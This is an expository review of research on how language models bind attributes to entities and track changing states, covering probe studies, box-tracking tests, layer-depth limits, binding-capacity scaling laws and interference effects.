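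In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained a probe (a simple classifier) to read the traits from the model's activations. The probe could learn several codes for the same trait, which the researchers call slots. One slot held the trait of the character being described, and another held the trait of the previous character. The two codes were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11 between the probe's weights, so the model can represent "this person is tall" and "the previous person was tall" at the same token without mixing them up. Earlier characters' traits were much harder to read, except for the first character's.

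The model used the previous-entity slot for only some questions. When asked who came after Alice, it relied on information about Alice at Bob's tokens, and patching those tokens changed its answer. It also used the slot to detect that two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. But patching the slot had almost no effect when the question was whether anyone was tall, or what the tall person was called. For those questions, the model took the answer from Alice's own tokens, although a probe could have read it from Bob's.

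Probe scores can therefore overstate what a model can do with the information in its activations, so they are a poor basis for a scaling law. They also change little with model size. With four slots, the probe read 50.3 percent of traits correctly from Qwen3-0.6B and 56.3 percent from Qwen3-32B, which has over 50 times as many parameters. With one slot, the two models differed by only 1 point, so most of the gain came from better information about earlier characters. Llama 3.3 70B, which is the largest of the three models and comes from a different family, scored 51.0 percent.

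Some sentences seem to require two bindings at a single word. Bogdan and Lindsey used sentence pairs such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." A model can't connect either person with food until it reaches the word "food", so it has to record both connections there or find a way around the problem. The researchers had each model complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares" without reasoning first.

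Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters in total), also made regular mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistently correct. A model that records only one of the two bindings at each word can still score 75 percent, by answering half the questions from that binding and guessing half of the rest correctly.

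Grammar alone does not explain the failures. Most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences stated the same facts, and they did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where a model can record each person's binding at a separate word. Within each family the more capable model did better, but this is weak evidence for an effect of size, because Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the sizes of the two best models. Bogdan and Lindsey did not examine the internals of those two models, so the models may store both bindings at one word or spread them over neighbouring tokens.

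### Gathering events at the question

So far the facts in each text have stayed the same. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when facts change, language models do not seem to keep a running picture of the scene and revise it after every event, as a person might.

Their texts describe objects in seven boxes and then give instructions that change the contents. Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach, one instruction adds a watch, and another moves an apple there from Box 0. The model has to complete "Box 1 contains the" with all three objects. To test whether CodeLlama 13B keeps track of every box, Tang and colleagues trained probes on its activations at the last token of this prompt. For objects mentioned in the text, a probe trained to identify which box held each object was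 right less than 30 percent of the time (chance was about 12 percent). A probe trained to detect only whether an object was in Box 1 was right almost 90 percent of the time (chance was about 50 percent). The activations encoded the contents of the box in the question but very little about the others.

They then checked whether the model processed the events for Box 1 one at a time across successive layers. If it did, the original contents should be readable in early layers and the final contents only in later ones. Instead, both became readable at around the same layers. The model appears to gather all the relevant events at once when it reaches the question. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't keep an updated record of the contents as it reads, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

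Adding an object works much like an ordinary binding, but removing one works differently and less reliably. The model attaches a "remove" tag to the object's name, which makes that object a less likely answer for every box. This causes no errors in the standard test, because each object exists in only one place. Tang and colleagues predicted that this method would fail in three other situations, and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the object wrongly disappeared from the answer.

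| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction removes a hat from a box that does not contain it, and the question is about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and an instruction removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| One instruction removes a peach, and a later one puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag in a single layer brought the object back in 59 to 74 percent of failures in the first two situations. This strongly supports the explanation, because a wrong one would be unlikely to predict both the errors and a way to repair them. Erasing the tag worked less well in the third situation, where the model also has to get the order of events right. The 70-billion-parameter model made far fewer errors, but the two models also differ in training, so size may not be the only reason.

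*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about swaps. In its example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and an instruction swaps the contents of R and S. The model leaves the original bindings in place when it reads the instruction. When asked about Box R, it switches from R's binding ID to S's and retrieves the sock from where the text first mentioned it.

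The mechanism uses few attention heads. Gemma 2 9B answered 89 percent of questions correctly with only 38 of its 672 heads, compared with 100 percent for the whole model and 34 percent for random sets of 38 heads. Oh and Demberg found similar circuits in three other models, the smallest of which has 3 billion parameters, so a model doesn't need to be very large to follow a single swap.

### Combining updates across layers

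A long series of swaps is harder to track than a single one, because the effect of each swap depends on the swaps before it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters.

Many of the models learned to combine the rearrangements in groups rather than apply them one at a time. This works because two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single one. Suppose there are eight. The first round combines the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, leaving four. The second round leaves two, and the third leaves one, which gives the final order. With the same method, 1,000 rearrangements take ten rounds. The model can carry out each round in later layers than the previous one, and all the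 combinations within a round happen at the same time.

Other models started with a shortcut. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an odd or an even number of swaps, and a model can compute which in a few layers by counting. This rules out half the possible final orders, and the model then narrows down the rest by combining groups. Models that used the shortcut tended to do worse on longer sequences. Size had little effect on which method a model learned. Architecture and pretraining mattered more, and in some cases the order of the training examples alone determined the method.

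Li and colleagues found that partial results build up over the layers, while Tang and colleagues found no sign of this. The two studies trained and tested models very differently. Li's models specialised in one task and, during training, had to give the correct order after every rearrangement. Tang's models had learned from ordinary text and code, and had to answer one question at the end. Tang and colleagues point out that their instructions name the objects, so a model can often find the answer without working out any intermediate state. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the grouping method for ordinary language. Neither study found a model that updates its representation of the scene one event at a time.

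### Limits from the number of layers

A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but its layers run in sequence, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another before the model produces its next token. If each layer could merge two groups of updates into one, ten layers would be enough for about 1,000 updates and twenty for about a million. At any fixed number of layers, a long enough text would exceed the limit.

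Some tasks avoid this limit. If each update replaces the old value, only the latest one matters, and a model can find it directly. Counting is also possible in a fixed number of layers, because an attention head can average over many tokens at once. Computer scientists believe no such shortcut exists for tracking rearrangements of five or more objects. This belief relies on the unproved conjecture that some problems in the class NC¹ are not in TC⁰, the class that covers everything a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute.

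Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that the number of layers needs to grow only very slowly. Their result covers recognising any regular language, which includes every tracking task with a fixed, finite number of possible states. For n updates, it is enough to have

layers = 4 × ⌈log2 n⌉ + 5

where the brackets mean rounding up. This guarantees that 32 layers can handle 64 updates and 80 layers can handle 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.) The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

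To see what training does find, they trained models on rearrangements of five objects and recorded the longest sequence that each could follow with at least 95 percent accuracy. In one series they varied the number of layers from 6 to 24 at a width of 512 numbers per token. In the other they kept 6 layers and varied the width from 128 to 1,024. The best models fitted

layers = 4.8 × log2 n − 15.8

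n = 7.2 × log2(width) − 41.7

with R-squared values of 0.93 and 0.98. Following a sequence twice as long takes about five more layers. Doubling the width adds only about seven updates.

These formulas show what a model can gain from a fourfold increase in parameters. Outside the embedding table, the parameter count is proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width.

| Layers | Width | Relative number of parameters | Longest sequence, from the fitted formulas |
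|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 512 | 1 | 23 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 4 | 30 |
| 24 | 512 | 4 | 313 |

The trained models did better than the proof's guarantee of 16 updates at 24 layers. The formula for width is less certain than its R-squared suggests because it is based on only four widths, but it agrees with another of Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems. That theorem says that if the conjecture is true and the number of layers is fixed, width must grow faster than any power of n.

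The type of update matters as much as the number of updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking tasks into four levels, using variables in a computer program as examples. At the easiest level, a value never changes. At the second, new values replace old ones. At the third, a new value depends on the old one, as in "add 5 to x". At the hardest, variables can swap values. Transformers with 275 million parameters learned the two easiest levels at the lengths used in training, but never fully learned the hardest.

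Four commercial models tested for the same paper, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the two easiest levels even in long texts. On the two hardest, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Their developers have not said how many layers the models have, so we can't tell from these results whether depth is the cause.

Changing the architecture, like adding layers, can overcome the limit. Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to attention, carries a table of numbers from one token to the next and updates it each time. Gated DeltaNet models with 275 million parameters fully learned the hardest level on sequences of the lengths used in training. The better of two versions also handled sequences about ten times longer. Forecasts based on transformer depth may therefore not apply to other architectures.

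### Written steps

Models can also get past the limit by writing out intermediate results, which researchers call chain of thought. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, and the model runs through all its layers again to produce the next one. Suppose a text describes 1,000 swaps among three boxes. If the model writes down the contents of the boxes after each swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time to the latest line. A fixed number of layers can do this however long the text is, provided the model finds the right line and copies it correctly every time.

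A model needs many more written steps than added layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model with a fixed number of layers is still confined to TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, while logarithmic growth is enough for layers. The added layers do not need their own parameters, because the proof also works for a model that repeats the same eight layers. This fits the earlier finding that repeating layers makes models better at combining facts.

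Written steps help with the other mechanisms too. Tang and colleagues found that one form of the remove tag weakens as instructions accumulate, and suggest that written steps help because the model carries each tag over less text. Bogdan and Lindsey note that reasoning models often rewrite "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" as two sentences, which gives each binding its own word.

### Width, depth and parameter count

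Width is the most obvious requirement for binding IDs and slots, because they all share the same list of numbers at each token, and a longer list has room for more directions that barely overlap. But none of these binding studies varied width alone, and a shortage of room seems an unlikely reason for the noisy positional signal, since twenty clauses are very few for a model with thousands of numbers per token. The problem may instead lie in how models learn to number clauses, which extra width would not necessarily fix. Researchers therefore have to measure directly how many bindings models of different sizes can hold.

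How well a model handles sentences that need two bindings at one word seems to depend more on the training recipe than on size, since a model with 671 billion parameters still made regular mistakes. Gathering events when the model reaches the question takes only a few dozen attention heads, which even small models have. Larger models may mainly be more reliable, for example at tracking a peach that is moved from one box to another.

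The case for depth is the strongest, because Merrill and Sabharwal varied it separately from width and the results agreed with the theory. Depth matters when each update depends on earlier ones and the model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Llama 3.1 70B has about nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but only 2.5 times as many layers (80 versus 32).

Stored knowledge depends much more on a model's total number of parameters than on its shape, but two models with the same number of parameters can have very different limits on tracking entities. A forecast of how well a larger model will track entities therefore also needs to account for its number of layers, its architecture and how much it can write before answering.

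## How many bindings a model can hold, by size

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many bindings models of different sizes can hold at once. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so a model ten times larger held about 6.6 times as many bindings. In a coarser test of models with up to 12 billion parameters, capacity grew much less regularly with size. One model family hardly improved with size, and newer models typically held several times as many bindings as older ones.

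### The task and the definition of capacity

Each text lists K entities, each with one task, in a form like "Jonas: cook". It ends with a question such as "The task for Jonas is:". Every task is a single token, and the answer counts as correct if the model gives the right task a higher probability than any other task in the pool. Random guessing from the whole pool would be right 4 percent of the time. The researchers can insert a block of unrelated text between the list and the question.

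They measure capacity relative to how well the model recalls a single binding:

r(K) = (recall with K bindings − chance) / (recall with one binding − chance)

Binding capacity, written K50, is the number of bindings at which r(K) falls to one half. If a model is right 94 percent of the time with one binding and chance is 4 percent, its capacity is the number of bindings at which it is right 49 percent of the time. To find that number, Ravulapalli and Chadha fit a logistic curve:

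r(K) = 1 / (1 + (K / K50)^β)

where β is the steepness of the decline.

A measured capacity of about 1.9 or less is little evidence that a model binds names to tasks. A model that ignored the names and picked at random from the tasks in the text would always be right with one binding, half the time with two and a third of the time with three, which would give it a measured capacity of about 1.9.

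### The fitted law

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured twelve models with lists of up to 64 bindings. For eleven of them, with 125 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they could calculate a capacity, and the best fit was

K50 = c × N^0.82

where N is the number of parameters and c a constant. The R-squared is 0.73. The confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so a tenfold larger model might hold anywhere from 4.7 to 18 times as many bindings. The interval excludes zero, which is fairly good evidence that size helps in this range, but it leaves the rate of growth very uncertain.

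The eleven models come from only four families (Pythia, OPT, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2), and models in the same family share much of their data and design. Leaving out one family at a time gives exponents between 0.76 and 1.09. The researchers found the law after looking at the data, and they say it still needs a test planned in advance.

The researchers left the twelfth model, OLMo-2-1B, out of the fit because its recall had not fallen to the halfway point even at 64 bindings. The fitted line predicts only about 10 to 15 bindings for a model of that size. As a check, they replaced the halfway point with the area under each model's recall curve, which they could calculate for all twelve models. Larger models still did better, with an R-squared of 0.80.

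### The sweep to 12 billion parameters

The coarser test covered 30 models from ten families. Each model's score was the smallest tested number of bindings at which its recall was below the halfway point. The highest possible score was 24 because the test had only 24 entity names. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded the smallest Pythia model, which recalled a single binding only 7 percent of the time.

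| Family | Parameters | Bindings at which recall fell below halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 3 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 4 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 6 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 4 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 24 (the maximum) |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 16 |

The largest Pythia model in the table has 29 times as many parameters as the smallest, so under the fitted law it should hold about 16 times as many bindings. It scored 4, and the smallest scored 3.

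The two tests conflict less when compared over the same range of model sizes. The law was fitted only to Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the coarse scores also rise up to that size, from 3 to 6. The two models that break the pattern are larger than any in the fit. The law may hold for small models and fail for larger ones, at least with Pythia's training recipe. Recall curves for models above 3 billion parameters would show whether it does.

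The two tests also give different results for some of the same models. OPT-1.3B scored 10 in the coarse test but had a capacity of 38 on the other test's fitted curve. Three GPT-2 models scored 3 in the coarse test, but in the other test the GPT-2 family could not recall single bindings well enough to be included. The scores are therefore not on a common scale. Small differences within the coarse test are also hard to interpret. The drop from 24 to 16 in the Qwen family may be a single step on the test's scale, since the only scores the paper gives for individual models are 3, 4, 6, 10, 16 and 24.

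### Older and newer training recipes

In the coarse test, the median score was 3 for the 17 models with recipes from before 2023 and 16 for the 12 newer ones. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the medians was 10 to 13, even when each family counted as one unit. A model could score close to 3 by picking at random from the tasks in the text, so the typical older model showed very little binding.

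Both groups had exceptions. OPT-6.7B, an older model, reached the maximum of 24, while the newer OLMoE scored only 6. Newer models also differ from older ones in data, tokenizer, architecture and training procedure, so the comparison cannot show which change helped.

Code in the training data is one plausible cause. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared base models with versions of them trained further on code. The versions trained on large amounts of extra code tracked entities better. Extra training on mathematics did not consistently help, and neither did alignment tuning, which makes a model more useful as an assistant. Ravulapalli and Chadha found something similar for binding. Four versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, from the base model to the finished assistant, all scored 16.

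On the fitted curves, by contrast, they found no detectable effect of recipe after controlling for size. This is weak evidence against an effect, because only three of the eleven models were new. A fourth new model, OLMo-2-1B, was left out because its capacity was too high to measure, and including it would probably have made the newer recipes look better.

They also considered whether newer models have more room to keep entities apart. The vectors for different entities overlapped less in newer models. But within a model, the entity's position in the list helped predict which questions the model would get wrong, while overlap added almost nothing to the prediction. This fits the account of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in which models lose track of position, better than a simple shortage of room.

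### The exponent at stricter recall requirements

Half of single-binding recall is a low standard for most uses. If an assistant has to keep 20 customers' orders apart, its users will want to know how many it can recall with 90 percent reliability. The fitted curve gives the number of bindings at which a model retains any share q of its single-binding performance:

K_q = K50 × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

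The steepness β ranged from 0.5 to 1.8, and models with higher capacities tended to have more gradual declines. A gradual decline starts earlier, so a stricter standard reduces these models' capacities by a larger factor. If β were the same for every model, a stricter standard would reduce every capacity by the same factor and leave the exponent at 0.82.

In a hypothetical example, one model is ten times the size of another. The smaller has a capacity of 5 and a β of 1.6, and the larger has a capacity of 33 and a β of 0.8.

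| Performance retained | Smaller model | Larger model | Ratio | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 33 | 6.6 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.22 |

The larger model is far better at the halfway point but only slightly better at 90 percent. Ravulapalli and Chadha derive this effect but do not measure it, so the actual exponent at 90 percent is unknown, though the correlation between steepness and capacity suggests it is probably below 0.82. With other values of β, the model with the lower capacity could even do better at a strict standard.

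### Distracting text

The fitted law comes from texts in which the question directly follows the list. When Ravulapalli and Chadha put 256 tokens of unrelated text between the list and the question, recall of even a single binding fell by about 14 percent in the median model. The loss was under 2 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 54 percent for Pythia-410M.

The measured drop in capacity depends on the baseline. The median model kept 54 percent of its capacity when the halfway point was calculated from each model's single-binding recall without the distracting text, and 96 percent when it was calculated from the lower single-binding recall with the text.

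For example, suppose distracting text cuts a model's single-binding recall from 94 percent to 76 percent. Chance is 4 percent, so its recall above chance falls from 90 points to 72. Suppose also that, with or without the text, the model keeps 62.5 percent of that margin at 6 bindings and 50 percent at 10. If capacity is the number of bindings at which the model keeps half of its single-binding margin in the same condition, it is 10 both with and without the text. If the threshold is instead half of the original margin, or 45 points, the model reaches it at 6 bindings when the text is present, since 62.5 percent of 72 is 45. Its measured capacity then drops from 10 to 6, even though extra bindings reduce its margin by the same proportion as before.

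The original standard is the better one for choosing a model for a real task because it measures how often the answer is right. By that standard, distracting text severely reduced performance. With eight bindings, eight models were right 27 to 96 percent of the time without distracting text, but only 10 to 31 percent of the time with 256 tokens of it. The models with the highest capacities were not reliably the least affected.

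### Competing values for the same entity

Text about the same entities can interfere more directly. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gave models a series of new values for each of up to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", and tested whether they could report the latest one. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. Most errors were earlier values of the right category. Among 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better, but the length of text a model could accept made no significant difference.

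To separate interference from length, Wang and Sun kept the text the same length and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories, but its accuracy fell below 5 percent with all 46. Input length therefore can't be the only cause of the errors, although reporting more categories also requires a longer answer.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) used a similar test on 39 models, asking for either the first value or the latest. Model size accounted for 49 percent of the variation in resistance to interference for first values, but only 6 percent for latest values. OpenAI's o1 ranked first of the 39 on first values and 35th on latest ones. The percentages are rough because the sample includes closed models such as GPT-5, whose sizes can only be estimated. Still, the results suggest that increasing a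 model's size may make it much better at recalling the first value in a text without making it better at recalling the latest.

A model can answer wrongly while still holding the right information. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave models a series of letters and asked whether the current letter matched the one a certain number of places back. Models often wrongly said yes when the match was at a neighbouring position. Even then, a probe could read the position of the match almost perfectly from their activations. Making the models' attention more selective barely helped, while suppressing the identity of the other letters helped in nearly every condition. The models had located the right letter, but the other letters interfered when the models used it to answer.

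Ravulapalli and Chadha prove that recall curves like theirs cannot distinguish a binding the model has lost from one it holds but cannot retrieve. If failed retrieval is the main problem, better training could raise capacity without more parameters.

### Extrapolation to a trillion parameters

OPT-1.3B's measured capacity of 38 gives a starting point for estimating the capacity of a much larger model:

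capacity = 38 × (N / 1.3 billion)^exponent

A model with a trillion parameters is about 770 times larger than OPT-1.3B.

| Exponent | Predicted capacity at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|
| 0.67 (bottom of the interval) | 3,400 |
| 0.82 (central estimate) | 8,900 |
| 1.25 (top of the interval) | 155,000 |

The highest prediction is about 46 times the lowest, and the true uncertainty is greater. The predictions start from OPT-1.3B, which raises them because its capacity is nearly three times what the fitted line gives for its size. Extending the line itself gives about 3,000 bindings at a trillion parameters. The models in the fit differ in size by a factor of only 22, and a trillion-parameter model would be about 360 times as large as the largest of them. If larger models level off as Pythia did, all these predictions are far too high.

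The estimate also depends on whether we count all of a model's parameters or only those it uses for each token. For a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses 30 billion per token, the smaller count gives about 500 bindings instead of 8,900. Wang and Sun found that mixture-of-experts models resisted interference no better than dense models of similar total size, and often only about as well as much smaller ones. This suggests that the total count would give too high an estimate for bindings, unlike for stored knowledge.

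Zahn and Chana (2026) ran the nearest thing to a test at this scale in *Facts as First-Class Objects*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists of facts about how strongly drugs act on their targets, such as "Erlotinib inhibits EGFR with IC50 = 2.3 nM", and asked for particular values. The model was right every time with lists of 10 to 7,000 facts. It also made no errors on a set of 1,000 facts chosen to be easy to confuse. A list of 8,000 facts was too long for the model's input, so the test ended before binding failed.

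Recall was still perfect at 7,000 facts, so the halfway point on this task must be higher than that. This result is compatible with the central estimate of 8,900 but cannot confirm it, because Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size and the task is different. GPT-4o, whose size is also undisclosed, scored zero with 3,000 facts. This sudden fall to zero is unlike the smaller models' gradual decline and may have a cause other than the number of bindings.

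### Small models trained on the task

The law also fails when extrapolated to smaller models. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained transformers with 5 million parameters directly on the binding task, and these held 3.7 bindings where the law predicts 0.14. The two numbers measure different things, so they caution that the ratio of 26 is not a measured gain from training. The 3.7 comes from the share of 400 training runs that learned the task at each number of bindings, while the 0.14 is the predicted halfway point for a model with only ordinary training.

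A capacity of 0.14 is also impossible by definition, because r(K) equals 1 at one binding and falls to one half only at more than one. The fitted line reaches one binding at roughly 55 million parameters, so the law cannot apply to smaller models. The experiment does show that a very small transformer can learn to hold a few bindings if its training requires it. In the runs that succeeded, doubling the number of bindings took about four to six times as many training steps.

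Linear-attention models, such as Gated DeltaNet, give stronger evidence that ordinary training leaves capacity unused. They carry a fixed-size table of numbers, called the state, from token to token. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small models of this kind to recall arbitrary pairs of tokens. The models could recall about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. With the state size held constant, increasing the number of parameters from 270,000 to 4.4 million made little difference.

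From a similar ratio, Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that one layer of a normal-sized language model could recall about 3,600 pairs. They trained such a layer on the task, and it recalled 3,442 out of 4,096. Yet the linear-attention language models they trained on web text, with about 340 million parameters, were clearly worse than a comparable transformer at reusing rare word pairs from much earlier in a text. Only 1.7 percent of tokens in the web text required such recall, so training put little pressure on the models to learn it. Repeating sentences within the training texts and giving more weight to tokens that depend on distant context closed the long-distance gap with the transformer. Lindqvist and Orvieto made these changes only in the last fifth of training and did not enlarge the model, though its general language modelling became slightly worse.

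Parameter count can be almost irrelevant in these architectures. In *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026), a design with a state 16 times larger held about 16 times as many pairs, with only 8 percent more non-embedding parameters. The 0.82 law therefore applies at most to transformers with ordinary training.

### Objects in images

Models that take images as input have to bind colours and shapes to objects, and several studies have found that they can do this for only a few objects at a time. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted up to about five objects accurately, but their accuracy dropped sharply at six or more.

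The difficulty depended on which features the objects shared, as well as on how many objects there were. Models could always find a green circle among red ones, even with 50 other objects in the image. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, where every other object shared either its colour or its shape, accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. Counting was also easiest when every object had its own colour and shape. A limit of five or six therefore depends on the kind of image and is not a fixed capacity of the model.

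Part of the problem may be how vision models summarise a scene. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) found that an image-level summary token held less than half of the information about which features belonged to which objects.

Changing the procedure can raise the limit without changing the model's size. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) tested a prompting method designed for counting on 2D images with 10 to 20 target objects. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 12 to 39 percent and Qwen2.5-VL's from 6 to 41 percent, but Claude Sonnet gained only 2 points. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) traced binding errors to attention that strayed to objects sharing a feature with the target. Training models to write down each object's coordinates in turn eliminated the binding errors on the paper's tasks. Like the written steps that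 help with long series of swaps, this lets a model handle one object at a time. None of these image studies compared a range of model sizes within one family, so they provide no exponent to compare with 0.82.

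## At what size models begin to track changing entities

Published estimates of the size at which models begin to track entities differ by a factor of more than 400. A model with 175 billion parameters failed one test in 2023, while a model with 410 million matched human readers on another in 2026. Most of the gap comes from differences between the tests rather than improvements in small models, since the smaller model, from the Pythia family, also dates from 2023.

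### The boxes test

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) identifies a flaw in an earlier study. That study used text describing beakers of coloured liquid and changes to their contents, and trained a probe to read each beaker's state from a model's activations. The probe was right about 75 percent of the time, but in 87.6 percent of cases the beaker either held its original contents or was empty, so the answer required little or no tracking. In the remaining cases, the probe was right only 3.1 percent of the time.

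Kim and Schuster then devised the seven-box texts that Tang and colleagues later used, each with up to 12 instructions. After two worked examples, a model must say what each box contains. An answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. Kim and Schuster sorted the answers by how many instructions had affected the box, because a model can answer for an untouched box by copying from the text. They also compared the models with a baseline that guesses up to three objects at random from those mentioned alongside the box.

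Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a guessing baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. After seven changes to a box, it still listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and two Flan-T5 models, with 250 million and 3 billion parameters, mostly repeated the original contents.

To find out why GPT-3.5 succeeded, Kim and Schuster compared six GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The three trained on large amounts of code did better than the three that were not, and one of the successful models had not been trained on human feedback. This suggested that code was the cause, but OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the GPT-3.5 models or much about their data.

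After further training on texts about boxes, T5-base, which is about the size of the smaller Flan-T5 model, was almost perfect on new texts of the same kind. When its training examples had at most two instructions, it got more than 45 percent of cases with more instructions right. The same network without pretraining nearly always answered that the box was empty. So a pretrained model with a few hundred million parameters can learn this task, although ordinary training on text had not made much larger models good at it.

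### Extra training on code

The follow-up by Kim and colleagues, which found that training on extra code improves tracking, tested open models on the boxes task. The extra code came to about 500 billion tokens for Llama 2 and 2 trillion for DeepSeek. The table shows accuracy on boxes affected by at least one instruction, calculated from their published breakdown. The random guesser scores 14 percent.

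| Model | Without extra code | With extra code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 6% | 11% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 18% | 40% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 49% | 59% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 6% | 38% |
| Gemma, 8 billion | 24% | 30% |

Size mattered as well as code. Without extra code training, Llama 2 improved from 6 to 49 percent with a tenfold increase in size, and the 70-billion-parameter model did better than the 13-billion-parameter model trained on extra code. A model therefore doesn't need specialised code training to pass this test, but it may still need some code, which developers commonly include in general training data, as they did for Llama 2.

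Some of the gain could come from extra training of any kind rather than from code, because Kim and colleagues had no models trained further on an equal amount of ordinary text.

Difficulty with the answer format also lowered the scores of small models. Kim and colleagues had to force every model to write its answer in the required form, which raised the overall score of the largest Llama 2 model from 55 to 62 percent. The smallest Llama 2 model still scored only 6 percent, worse than the guesser. Its chat version, which had extra training in following instructions, scored 25 percent. The same kind of training added only about 6 points at 13 billion parameters and 4 at 70 billion. The smallest model had probably learned more about tracking than its score showed.

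### Small models and longer sequences

In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Raman and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied rearrangements of objects) tested much smaller models, from the TinyStories, GPT-2 and Pythia families. They plotted accuracy for different model sizes, numbers of possible states and numbers of changes, but did not fit a formula, despite the title.

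The first of three tasks describes objects moving between boxes and asks where a particular object is. The second describes actions that lead from one state to another, with the states labelled by letters. For example, action M might lead from state a to state b, and action K back to a. The model then has to say where M leads next. In the third, people in a shop each get a different fruit, and the model uses clues to work out which fruits someone could still have.

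Larger GPT-2 models located objects more accurately, but accuracy fell as the numbers of boxes and moves grew, partly because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more boxes. Scores were much lower on the fruit task, where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia 1B performed about equally.

On the letter task, accuracy generally improved as the sequence of moves grew longer, although longer sequences should be harder to track. A longer sequence is also more likely to include an earlier example of the same move, which the model can repeat. When Li and colleagues patched activations, they found that information about the action was not reaching the point where the model produced its answer. They concluded that the models were probably matching patterns. Size was not the only influence here either, since a TinyStories model with 33 million parameters did worse than a Pythia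 model with 14 million.

On the boxes task, the most important attention heads in GPT-2 XL attended mainly to the destination in the last instruction that moved the object. This is enough to find the object without tracking any of its earlier moves.

### Short stories and human readers

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) replaced the lists of instructions with short stories about someone tidying a room. The stories have five levels of difficulty, ranging from one object put in one place to four objects and four places. In the harder stories, the question is sometimes about an object mentioned early and sometimes about one mentioned late, so naming the most recent place won't always work.

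The researchers tested each model in two ways. In the choice test, they compared the probabilities the model gave to two possible next sentences, only one of which described taking the object from the right place. In the answer test, the model had to name the place. Human participants did similar tasks, choosing between options or writing an answer.

People averaged 79.3 percent on the choice test and 75.3 percent on the answer test. The accuracy of their written answers fell from 87.2 percent at the easiest level to 65.0 percent at the fourth, the hardest they faced. Whether the object appeared early or late made no significant difference. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect at every level.

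On the choice test, where guessing gives 50 percent, Pythia rose from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron put the model with 410 million parameters at human level. They also fitted a curve to the Pythia results, which amounts to

odds of a correct choice ∝ N^0.43

where N is the number of parameters and the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise a score of 80 percent to 91 or 92. For OLMo 2, leaving out its largest model, the exponent was 0.36. The formula has no floor at 50 percent, so it can't describe models small enough to be guessing.

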